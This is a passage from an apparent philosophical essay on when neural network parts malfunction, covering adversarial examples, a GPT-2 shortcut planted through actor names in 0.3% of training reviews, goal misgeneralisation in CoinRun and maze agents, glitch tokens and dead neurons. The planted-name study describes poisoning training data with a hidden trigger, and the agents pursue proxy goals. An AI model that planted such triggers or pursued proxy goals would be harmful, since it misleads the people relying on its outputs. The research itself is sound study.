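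where the distance (the Jensen–Shannon distance) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score near 1 means that the other networks also treat the altered image as belonging to a different class. A score near 0 means that they hardly notice the change, so the weakness is probably peculiar to the target.

The mix depends on the strength of the attack. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10. The last column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

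| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| **1 level** | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| **3 levels** | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| **5 levels** | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| **8 levels** | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Weak attacks mostly exploit bugs, which apparently takes smaller pixel changes. Once the attacker can change pixels enough to manipulate predictive features, nearly all successful attacks do so. Sharpness-aware training removes many of the bugs but does not make predictive features harder to manipulate. Manipulating them still took a pixel change of about 3 levels on average, compared with 13 for an adversarially trained network.

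Crawford and colleagues checked their measure by altering attacked images with the same random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that they had used as augmentations during training. Training with these changes encourages a network to rely on cues that survive them. After the changes, 95.1% of the ordinary attacks still produced the attacker's chosen answer. Only 3.9% of the attacks designed not to transfer still produced that answer, and for 85.7% the network went back to the right one. The non-transferring attacks therefore depend on a very exact arrangement of pixels.

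Crawford and colleagues caution that the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum. The measure also assumes that networks trained from different random starts learn much the same predictive features, which may not be true of every design or dataset.

### Which of these failures are malfunctions

When an attacker exploits a predictive cue, the component that detects the cue is sound. In the cow and camel classifier, the pixel-pattern component detects a camel's texture because the attacker has added that texture to the picture, much as someone might spread sand under a cow before photographing it. Of the five verdicts, the one that fits is a sound part that training selected for the wrong effect. On Millikan's account, a Normal condition is also missing, because the texture no longer matches the label.

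We can dispute whether the effect was wrong. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a fundamentally human phenomenon, since people decide which changes to a picture are too small to matter. If the designers wanted a classifier that ignores such changes, the hidden cue is not part of the intended task. But a hospital that wants the most accurate reading of clean, standard images might value the roughly 12 percentage points that Mouton and colleagues' network lost when adversarial training discouraged it from using hidden cues. Mouton and colleagues think the choice should depend on where the network will be used.

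Interference is a side effect of storing many features, which lowers the loss but makes the features overlap. There was therefore selection *of* the overlaps but not selection *for* the false signals they produce. The "wheel" feature can still do its job when few other features are active, which was the Normal condition throughout training. Floridi and colleagues' notion of misfunction, doing a job while causing an unwanted effect, fits better than malfunction. However, they require the effect to be avoidable, and it is unclear whether a network of the same size could avoid interference without giving up features it needs.

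There is a stronger case that the negative bias has failed, because training plausibly selected it for suppressing interference, and during an attack it lets interference through. But this doesn't make the bias defective, just as a healthy kidney isn't defective because a huge dose of poison overwhelms it. The bias would be malfunctioning if a memory error had set it to zero, so that it also let through interference from ordinary pictures.

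A blind spot found in only one network looks most like a defect. Other networks from the same training program answer correctly, so this one falls short of what the program usually produces, and it is natural to compare the blind spot to a congenital defect. But the other networks have blind spots of their own, so none of them is sound in every respect. A low score on Crawford and colleagues' measure also does not identify a faulty component. As with the network that never developed a name mover, we may have to say that the network is defective although no single part of it malfunctions.

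Even that may be too harsh, because successful training can produce blind spots. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. By the time it had memorised almost all the wrong labels, a change ninety times smaller than a robust classifier could withstand could reverse its classification. Memorising those labels lowered the training loss, so the components responsible did what training selected them for, and the blind spots were a side effect. In other networks, a blind spot may lie so far from any training image that nothing in training shaped the response there, in which case the response has no function, like that of the component that happened to react to snow.

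The mechanism behind an attack is also hard to identify. Crawford and colleagues measure whether other networks have the same weakness, which is not quite the same as whether the attack uses a predictive cue. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, all the attacks exploited interference, but between 5% and 98% of them transferred to another network, depending on how strongly correlations in the data constrained the arrangement of features. An attack through interference could therefore score like a bug on Crawford and colleagues' measure in one case and like a predictive feature in another. Gorton and Lewis even suggest that interference explains the relabelling experiment, because the alterations activate mixtures of useful features from which a new network can learn.

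Researchers could learn more by examining the component that an attack activates. If tests on saved versions of the network suggest that training selected the component for detecting a real cue, researchers could check whether the attack changed that cue in the picture or activated the component only through overlaps with other features. A single attack may do both, so one component can respond correctly to a planted texture while another signals something that isn't there.

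## Shortcut features and circuits that misgeneralise

A network can rely on the wrong cue even when nobody has tampered with its input, as the cow and camel classifier does with sand. Researchers have traced some of these shortcuts to particular components in real networks. The components usually work properly, which makes it harder to say what has gone wrong when the network fails.

### Actors' names in film reviews

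Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a shortcut in film reviews and then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that used it. They arbitrarily chose a "Good" actor and a "Bad" actor. In 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, about 0.3%, they replaced an actor's name with the Good actor's if the review was positive and with the Bad actor's if it was negative. They then trained GPT-2 to label short extracts as positive or negative.

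With the original names, the model labelled 77% of unseen reviews correctly. Its accuracy fell to 54% on positive reviews that named the Bad actor and to 33% on negative reviews that named the Good one. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model mislabelled every review with a misleading name.

To find the components responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues patched in activations from a run with a neutral name, one component at a time. Head 11.2, an attention head in the last layer, had the largest effect on the answer, and heads 10.10 and 10.6 had smaller effects. Early layers add information about the actor at the name's position in the text. The heads attend to that position and push the answer towards a label.

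In GPT-2, the activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it. The heads therefore use activations from a point in the review that later words have not influenced. This is why Eshuijs and colleagues describe the decision as premature, even though the most important head is in the last layer.

They then switched the three heads off. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after.

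| Review | Name in the review | Heads on | Heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | Good actor | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| **Positive** | original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| **Positive** | Bad actor | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| **Negative** | Good actor | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| **Negative** | original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| **Negative** | Bad actor | 88.7% | 74.8% |

The average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name shrank from 30 percentage points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with their original names barely changed. The heads also helped when the name and the label agreed, as they always did in the 72 training reviews. This is good evidence that training shaped the heads to turn these names into labels, although tests on versions saved during training would provide better evidence. When a positive review names the Bad actor, the heads still turn the name into a label.

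Switching the heads off lowers accuracy by an average of 11.1 points when the planted name agrees with the label and raises it by 24.4 points when it does not. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the heads therefore improve accuracy only if the names agree with the labels more than about 69% of the time. A change in the mix of reviews could make the heads harmful even if the model's weights stayed the same.

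Results like these depend on removing the intended head. Huang (2026) points out in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that an attention layer mixes the outputs of its heads before passing them on, so blanking out a slice of the layer's final output does not remove any one head. On a copying task, scores from this faulty method had a correlation of only 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. Eshuijs and colleagues seem unlikely to have made this mistake, because blanking out an arbitrary slice would probably not affect the planted names so much and the original names so little.

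However, the three heads account for only part of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews. When Eshuijs and colleagues copied only this circuit's activations from a run with the Bad actor into a run with a random name, they reproduced a little over half of the drop.

### Shortcuts that involve the whole network

Other shortcuts are harder to identify. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) identified three heads in a chest X-ray model that seemed to carry a misleading signal from annotations on the images. Switching off all three changed about 10% of the model's predictions, but did so at least as often for ordinary images as for annotated ones. The paper concludes that other components carry the signal too. The model may just as well make little use of the annotations, since a head can attend to an annotation without the annotation affecting the model's prediction.

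Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, approached the problem through training. They built shortcuts into three collections of images, for example by placing each kind of bird on a matching background. They divided each network into six blocks of layers, then trained some blocks on the skewed images and others on balanced images, in which the background did not predict the bird. Finally, they compared the networks' errors on balanced test images, using two measures:

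encoding by early blocks = error(all skewed) − error(early balanced, late skewed)

forgetting by early blocks = error(early skewed, late balanced) − error(all balanced)

Encoding is how much the early blocks increase later blocks' reliance on the shortcut. Forgetting is the harm that remains even if the later blocks are trained on balanced images, presumably because the early blocks no longer supply enough information about the bird. Adding one block at a time to the "early" group shows how much each contributes. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on the bird images.

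| Block | Share of encoding | Share of forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| **2** | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| **3** | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| **4** | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| **5** | 35.4% | 28.6% |
| **6 (last layer)** | 0.4% | 67.0% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut while deep layers mostly forget the real cue. "Shallow" is relative, since the fifth of the six blocks contributes most to encoding here. But encoding came before forgetting in all the networks they tested, and no single block accounted for all of the encoding or all of the forgetting.

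These findings are compatible with those of Eshuijs and colleagues, who asked which parts of a finished model carry the shortcut to the answer, whereas Tsoy and Konstantinov asked which parts would have had to learn from different data to avoid it. Many layers can help a network learn a shortcut even if only a few heads use it in the finished model. The data also differed. Only 0.3% of the film reviews contained a planted name, so GPT-2 still had to learn from the other words. In nearly every skewed image, the background was enough to identify the bird, so the networks had much less need to learn about the birds themselves.

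### Whether forgetting is a failure

Across the settings in Tsoy and Konstantinov's main comparison, the last layer accounted for between 67% and 88% of forgetting. The last layer only weighs the features it receives, so most of the forgetting they measured is milder than the word suggests, which is that the network has lost an ability it was supposed to keep.

ResNet-18 misclassified 2.1% of the balanced bird images after training on balanced images, and 18.2% after training on skewed ones. When only the last layer was trained on balanced images, the error was about 7.5%, calculated from the reported figures. Most of the information about the bird was therefore still available, but the last layer of the network trained on skewed images gave it too little weight. The components that supplied this information had not failed. The last layer had not failed either, because relying on the background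 had lowered the training loss.

The rest of the forgetting is a genuine loss in earlier blocks. These networks were pretrained on a large image collection, so some components may once have detected beaks or feathers and then stopped. Like the name mover retrained on computer code, any such components have lost their old function along with the ability to perform it, so they are not malfunctioning.

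Training could easily cause this loss, because once one component reduces the error, less remains to train the others. With the usual cross-entropy loss function, an image's contribution to a weight's update is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives to the right answer. Once the background has raised p from 0.5 to 0.99, the image's effect on the bird detectors is only a fiftieth as large. The detectors can then drift or acquire other functions. However, measurements on whole blocks cannot show whether this happened to any particular detector.

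### An agent that runs past the coin

Reinforcement learning produces a similar problem with goals. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

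The agent's score is a misleading measure of this behaviour. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. But a program that made random rightward moves got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters.

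Unlike the language model with the flipped reward, this agent learned from a correct reward, which it received for the coin and never for reaching the wall. So if we apply the reward as a general rule, the agent fails by the training objective when it runs past a coin. But only the rewards that the agent actually received could shape its components, and in every training level a component that moved the agent right led to as much reward as one that moved it towards the coin. On the selected-effect account, a component's function depends on these actual rewards, so the components did not malfunction when the agent ran past the coin.

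Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last 20% of each level. Armstrong and colleagues instead used their company's own algorithm to generate two hypotheses about what had earned the reward. Both fitted the original training levels perfectly, so those levels could not determine which to choose, but a person could choose by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

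Langosco and colleagues also compared two parts of the agent: the actor, which chooses moves, and the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to judge the actor's moves. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Although the same rewards had shaped both parts, the critic had apparently learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right. We therefore cannot infer what one part of an agent is for from what another part responds to.

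### A maze network that tracks the cheese

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks, which was trained on mazes where the cheese was always in a five-by-five region in the top right corner. They tested it on about 5,200 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and it had to choose between going to the cheese and going to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three measures of distance, such as the number of steps to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The network therefore seems to have two goals and to pursue one or the other depending on the maze.

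About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at the grids and found 11 channels with high activations wherever the cheese was. They then replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the decisive square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

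Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by raising just one of the network's 32,768 activations at that stage, in one of the 11 channels. The agent often went to the location matching that activation instead of the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

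The agent is more likely to miss the cheese when it is far away. This may not be because the channels fail to register distant cheese, since they also had high activations for cheese in other parts of the maze. The redirected agent sometimes ignored the edited location too. In those cases the signal was certainly present, because the researchers had put it there, so the later layers must have given it too little weight compared with whatever draws the agent to the corner.

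During training, a signal for the cheese's position would have helped the agent find the right square within the corner region, which plausibly explains why the channels exist. They still provide this signal when the cheese is outside that region. So a component can track the intended goal accurately even in an agent that often fails to reach it.

### Competent in the wrong direction

An agent that misses the cheese might be heading for something else, or it might just be bad at mazes. To tell the difference, Langosco and colleagues estimated from an agent's path how likely it was to be pursuing some goal rather than following a fixed program with no goal. On a small grid, the estimated probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was more than 99.9% when it went efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 7% when it got stuck after starting from an unfamiliar square.

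By their definition, an agent misgeneralises its goal if it acts in a goal-directed way and its reward is low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that they formally defined goal-directedness but not low reward. Somebody still has to decide how badly an agent must do before it counts as failing.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used a more direct check. They trained agents in three kinds of maze, each with a true goal and a proxy goal that usually required the same behaviour. For example, the true goal might be to reach the cheese and the proxy to reach the top left corner. They varied the proportion of "distinguishing" levels, in which an agent pursuing the proxy could miss the true goal.

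When an agent scored badly on distinguishing levels, the researchers also measured its score on ordinary levels and calculated what it would have scored on the distinguishing levels if the proxy had been the goal. Both scores were high for the agents that went to the corner instead of the cheese. An agent that had lost its ability to navigate would have scored badly on all three measures. The check was less clear in a third environment, where agents had to collect keys to open chests. The proxy was hard to define, so the researchers counted how many keys the agent carried.

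They also proved that ordinary training can permit this kind of failure. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, and scores on each level run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so

average shortfall ≤ α

Training that accepts any agent whose average score is within ε of the best possible can accept this agent if α is no greater than ε. In practice, agents misgeneralised until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing in two of the environments, and about 1% in the third.

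The proposed remedy is to concentrate training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning it falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent can see the whole level and training reduces its worst average regret to within ε of the minimum, its average regret is at most ε on any mixture of levels. Existing methods only approximate this. The best one worked at every tested proportion above zero, but it needed the exact best score for each level. With estimated scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the environment with keys and chests.

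The check on proxy scores shows that an agent is competent, but not that all its components are sound. Mini and colleagues could often make their agent ignore the cheese, while still moving through the maze competently, by subtracting a particular pattern of activations. If a memory error had the same effect, the agent would score well on the corner goal and badly on the cheese goal, like one that had learned the wrong goal in training. To tell a damaged agent from a mistrained one, an engineer would have to compare the agent's weights with an earlier copy or run tests on versions saved during training.

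### Sound parts in a failing system

The heads that read actors' names are the strongest case for saying that these components function properly. Like the sand detector, they do what training selected them for even when the model's answer is wrong, and they would help again if the names became reliable cues.

Like the gas range without a heat shield, the program can fail at its intended task without containing a faulty part. An engineer might object that the company wanted a program that judges reviews, so a part that makes it judge them by the cast is bad, whatever the part's history. But to call head 11.2 faulty, we would need to know what a sound version of it would have done instead, and we cannot infer that from the company's wish for accurate labels.

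The intended task can set a standard for a component if someone chooses the component for that task. Suppose engineers use one of the cheese-tracking channels as a cheese detector in another program. They have then given the channel a function, and it malfunctions by their standard if a later update stops it responding to cheese. Developers can also choose components indirectly, by training several networks and keeping the one that does best on realistic tests. But if those tests contained only reviews with their original names, the name-reading heads would have made almost no difference to the choice. They would have been kept only because they were part of the chosen network, so the company's choice would not have given them the function of judging reviews.

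It therefore makes more sense to say that the system fails at the intended task than that these components malfunction. A component would malfunction, however, if it had a function from earlier training and lost the ability to perform it while the function still applied. For example, if fine-tuning on film reviews damaged a head that the model still needed for grammatical English, the head would be malfunctioning, even though training caused the damage.

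### When one part serves both purposes

Some components help with both the intended task and the shortcut. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studied a model that had 448 attention heads and often relied on names as a shortcut. No single head was responsible. The ten heads with the largest effects accounted for 29% of the total effect, and switching them off lowered accuracy with the original names from 90.3% to 87.5%. Switching off the top 80 lowered it to 41.9%, and the paper concludes that these heads do more than read names. That is probably true of some of them, but such a large ablation can disrupt a network in other ways, so the fall in accuracy does not show what any one head contributes.

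The mazes with keys and chests are a clearer example. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. In a maze with three chests and ten keys, whatever draws the agent towards keys serves the intended task for the first three keys and wastes time on the other seven. This part of the agent does the same thing each time, so it would be odd to say that it works three times and then breaks. Langosco and colleagues compare such proxies to people's desire for rich food, which helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce but which people pursue for its own sake.

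People can also disagree about whether a cue is a shortcut. When Eshuijs and colleagues applied their method to reviews without planted names, it picked out words such as "good" and also ratings such as "4/10", which they call a known shortcut. A rating is excellent evidence of what the reviewer thought of the film, so a head that detects ratings does what a cinema needs if it wants to know which films people liked. But if researchers want to find out whether a model can understand a written opinion, the same head lets the model answer without understanding it. The head's history and its effect on the answer are the same in both cases, and only the intended task differs.

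## Glitch tokens, dead units and other parts with no history of use

A component that training never selected for anything has no function, so it cannot malfunction. The snow component that turned a cow into a camel was an invented example, but real networks contain many parts that were never selected for anything. Most language models have vocabulary entries that training hardly touched, and some have neurons that never seem to respond to anything.

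### How a token can miss its training

A program called a tokeniser divides text into tokens before a language model receives it. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works from.

Engineers usually build the tokeniser before they train the model, often using a different collection of text for each. In the most common tokenisation method, byte-pair encoding, a program starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the tokeniser's text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this tens of thousands of times. If a string is common in the tokeniser's text but absent from the model's training text, the vocabulary includes a token that the model never encounters.

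The embedding of such a token is never used on a training example, so the gradient of the loss with respect to it is always zero. It keeps its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay.

The model also has an output row for each token, a second list of numbers that determines how probable the token is as the next one. Here training does have an effect. With the usual loss, the gradient on a token's score is

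p − y

where p is the probability the model gives the token, and y is 1 if the token really came next and 0 if it did not. For a token that never comes next, the gradient is always p, which is positive, so every step lowers the score. Training leaves the model with no way to read the token and a strong disposition not to write it.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, found glitch tokens by accident. They had clustered the embeddings of OpenAI's GPT vocabulary and were looking for the token nearest the center of each cluster. The same odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 responded to " guiActiveUn" with "You are a banana."

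They then tested all 50,257 tokens and found 374 that the models could not repeat properly. They classed about 133 of these as truly weird and the other 241 as merely confused. The confused ones were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokeniser's text included web pages that the training text left out, and this explanation is now accepted. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp III: Glitch token archaeology* (2023), traced many of the strings to their origins. Some were usernames from a Reddit forum where people count by posting ever-larger numbers. Others came from the code of online shops, and ten came from the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program.

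Some glitch tokens are by-products of building longer ones. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* points out that " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 in the vocabulary and " TheNitromeFan" is number 42,090. Byte-pair encoding numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so the shorter string probably almost never occurred outside the longer one. Wherever the longer string appears, the tokeniser merges the shorter token into the longer one, so the model never receives the shorter token.

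The shorter token can still matter to the tokeniser. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe "rastructure", a glitch token in the language model Qwen3.8-27B. When they deleted the merge rule that creates it, the tokeniser could no longer assemble "Infrastructure" and instead split the word into three pieces, which the model handled badly. So a token's merge rule can be useful even when its embedding is not.

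### Finding under-trained tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins treated closeness to the centre of all the embeddings as a sign of a glitch token, but this did not work for every model. In the largest version of GPT-2, glitch tokens tended to be as far from the centre as possible.

Sander Land and Max Bartolo developed a more general method in 2024, in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They start with entries that are certain to be untrained, such as spare rows that engineers add to round off the size of the vocabulary, and look for other tokens with similar weights. If a model has separate input and output rows, a useful indicator is the norm of the input embedding,

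‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

which is typically small for a token that training never touched. If the model uses the same row for both purposes, they compare the directions of the rows instead, because training pushes the rows of all unseen tokens in much the same direction. They then prompt the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens. A token counts as verified if the model never gives it a probability of even 1% when it should come next. Verified tokens usually make up between about 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

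Recent models still have under-trained tokens. UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text as bytes, never uses 13 of the 256 possible byte values. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) examined four models, including Qwen3.8-27B, and looked for tokens for high byte values with embedding norms far below those of trained tokens. In every model, these were exactly the tokens for the 13 unused values. According to *From Where Words Come* (2026), 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing computer code, were variable names or parts of them. The paper argues that engineers could prevent many of these tokens by limiting the influence of a few large code repositories on the tokeniser.

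Other researchers look for strange behaviour instead of strange weights. *GlitchMiner* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches for tokens that make the model most uncertain about what comes next. Tang and colleagues asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of the tokens failed at least one test, and 15% to 29% of those failed only the counting test. These figures aren't comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because a model may have seen a token millions of times without learning how many letters it has.

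### Why a dead unit stays dead

A dead unit is a neuron that outputs zero on every input. Take the kind of neuron introduced earlier, often called a ReLU:

z = w · x + b, h = max(0, z)

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, b a constant called the bias, and h the output. The gradient for the incoming weights is

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂h · g · x

where g is 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative. If z is negative on every training input, g is always 0, so neither the weights nor the bias receives any update. The weights that carry the neuron's output onwards do not change either, because their gradients are proportional to h, which is also zero.

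Weight decay can't revive a dead neuron if it shrinks the weights w and bias b by the same factor, because the pre-activation z then moves closer to zero without changing sign. The neuron can then revive only if earlier layers change its inputs. If the engineers exempt biases from decay, a neuron with a positive bias can also revive once its weights have shrunk enough.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Elena Voita and colleagues found that more than 70% of the neurons in some early layers of Meta's 66-billion-parameter OPT model never activated on a large and varied collection of text. OPT models use ReLUs. Many newer models use smoother activation functions that let through a little gradient when a neuron's input is negative, so fewer of their neurons are strictly dead.

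A unit that never activates on a test dataset is not necessarily dead. A unit that activates on one token in a million has about a 5% chance of never activating across three million tokens, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. If the deployed model then processes a billion tokens a day, that unit will activate about a thousand times daily.

Researchers in reinforcement learning also count neurons that are nearly silent. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ghada Sokar and colleagues gave each neuron the score

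average size of its output ÷ average for its layer

and called it dormant if the score was below a threshold. The share of dormant neurons grew during training, and resetting them periodically improved the agents' results. But resetting every neuron with a low score could destroy a part that works, such as the Georgian-script component.

Dormant neurons may contribute to loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the two-thousandth, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Continually resetting a few little-used neurons prevented the decline. But Clare Lyle and colleagues found in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (2023) that plasticity often declines without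 any such neurons, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

A neuron is not malfunctioning just because it has become hard to train. Gradient descent favours weights that lower the current loss, regardless of how easy they will be to change later. Engineers who want a network to keep learning have to add trainability as a standard themselves.

### Four ways to be idle

Idle parts may look the same in a record of activations, but their histories differ.

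If a token never appears in the training data, its embedding contributes to no answer during training. The same is true of a neuron that is dead from the start because of its random initial weights. Neither part has a selected-effect function, so neither can malfunction.

Some parts were once used and are now idle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an emu's wings, which descend from wings that selection favoured for flight but no longer have the function of flight. Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg reach this conclusion by dividing a trait's lineage wherever selection for some effect starts or stops. On their account, a present-day trait has only the functions that belong to its own segment.

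This works well when training has found a better way to do a component's job and the component has faded. It works less well when inputs that call for the job no longer appear. Suppose engineers fine-tune a model briefly on text that contains no Georgian. Selection for recognising Georgian script stops, so by this method the Georgian component loses its function, although it would still help with the next Georgian prompt. Schwartz suggested adding that traits that no longer vary keep their function as long as they are still useful. With that addition, the Georgian component keeps its function and the emu's wings still lack the function of flight.

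The backup heads in GPT-2 contribute more when the name movers fail. Whether backing them up is a function depends on whether such failures occurred during training. They probably did, because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero at each step. A head that filled the gap would have lowered the loss then. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout. In those models, compensation may be a side effect of how the layers normally work together. If so, a layer that failed to compensate would not be malfunctioning.

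Suppose a neuron has one input between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, so that z is always between 0.1 and 0.6. If the neuron's output keeps raising the loss, gradient descent may gradually lower the weight and bias until the neuron is silent. Training has then selected against the neuron's activity, and it has no function left.

A single oversized step could have the same result. If it lowered the bias to −0.9, the highest possible value of z would be −0.4, and the neuron would be dead. But suppose the neuron had been detecting curves, and the rest of the network still depended on this information. Training favoured the neuron for an effect it can no longer produce, so it is malfunctioning, much as if a memory error had changed the bias. If training continues and other neurons start detecting curves instead, the dead neuron becomes more like the emu's wings.

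### Where the fault lies when a glitch token disrupts a model

An untrained embedding can ruin an answer when nothing else in the model seems broken, which is puzzling if the embedding has no function.

On the selected-effect account, it is difficult to argue that the embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" inherits a function from its type. The argument is that ordinary embeddings provide later layers with information about which token is present, so perhaps this one is supposed to do so too, as a malformed heart is supposed to pump. But every embedding in a model has the same format, so structure does not separate malformed members of the type from things that do not belong to it. The untrained embedding is also not a copy of one that worked. When OpenAI reused GPT-2's vocabulary for GPT-3, it copied the list of strings, not the trained numbers.

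Attributing functions by inheritance would also count too many parts as faulty. The developers of GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, added 143 dummy entries to bring the vocabulary to a convenient 50,400. The embeddings of these entries are untrained, as are those of the 13 byte values that UTF-8 never uses, but nobody would call them defective. People can type " SolidGoldMagikarp", however, and the designers wanted the model to cope with whatever people type. That makes the glitch token a failure of the product at its intended task, but it does not give the embedding a function.

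Another reply is that the later layers are at fault, since they receive the embedding and produce the strange answer. *GlitchProber* (2024) provides evidence that the disturbance reaches them, because it detects glitch tokens from unusual attention scores and activations in a model's intermediate layers. But Tang and colleagues' repair suggests that these layers are mostly sound and are working in unusual conditions. Without changing the model, they replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. On average, 85% of the glitch tokens then passed all three tests. The later layers could do the job when they received embeddings that training had shaped, which are a Normal condition for them.

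The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the method tried several spellings for each token and kept one that worked. When Tang and colleagues split each token into the two pieces from which the tokeniser had built it, they fixed only 38% to 44% of the failures in three models, so many failures persisted even with ordinary tokens as input. Some of these may have persisted because the later layers never had the necessary ability, such as counting letters, and a layer does not malfunction by lacking an ability that training never favoured.

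Part of the strange behaviour comes from a component that is working. The output row of an unseen token lowers the loss by keeping the token improbable, which is plausibly the row's selected effect. The row still keeps the token improbable when a user asks the model to repeat it. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post pointed out that GPT-2 uses the same row for input and output, so its row for " SolidGoldMagikarp" has a function in producing output but none in processing input.

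Tokens whose embeddings were updated only a few times in training are harder to classify. When asked in 2025 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam. The answer was wrong but close in meaning, so training had probably given the embedding some content. It is vague whether a few updates are enough to give an embedding a function, just as it is vague how malformed a lump of tissue must be before it no longer counts as a heart.

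### Networks made by chance or by hand

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman would walk out of the swamp and greet Davidson's friends, but its heart would have no selected-effect function because it arose by accident.

Suppose a random number generator happened to write a file identical to GPT-2 small. Its name movers would copy names as well as the original's do. If a memory error then stopped one of them from working, it would not be malfunctioning under the selected-effect account, although the same error in the original model would cause a malfunction. An engineer would see the same symptoms in both models and repair them by restoring the same bit.

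This is a real problem for the account, though a small one. The coincidence would involve about four billion bits, and Millikan's reply that such doubles never occur works as well here as it does for hearts. The oddity would also end quickly if people copied the file because it was useful, since the heads in the copies would then have functions for the usual reason.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues left the random weights of an image classifier unchanged and searched for connections to keep. They found a subnetwork that matched the accuracy of a smaller trained classifier. The search kept or discarded connections according to how they affected the loss, so the surviving connections have selected-effect functions even though chance produced their weights. They are more like dark moths, which arose by chance mutation and spread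 by selection, than the weights of an ordinary trained network are.

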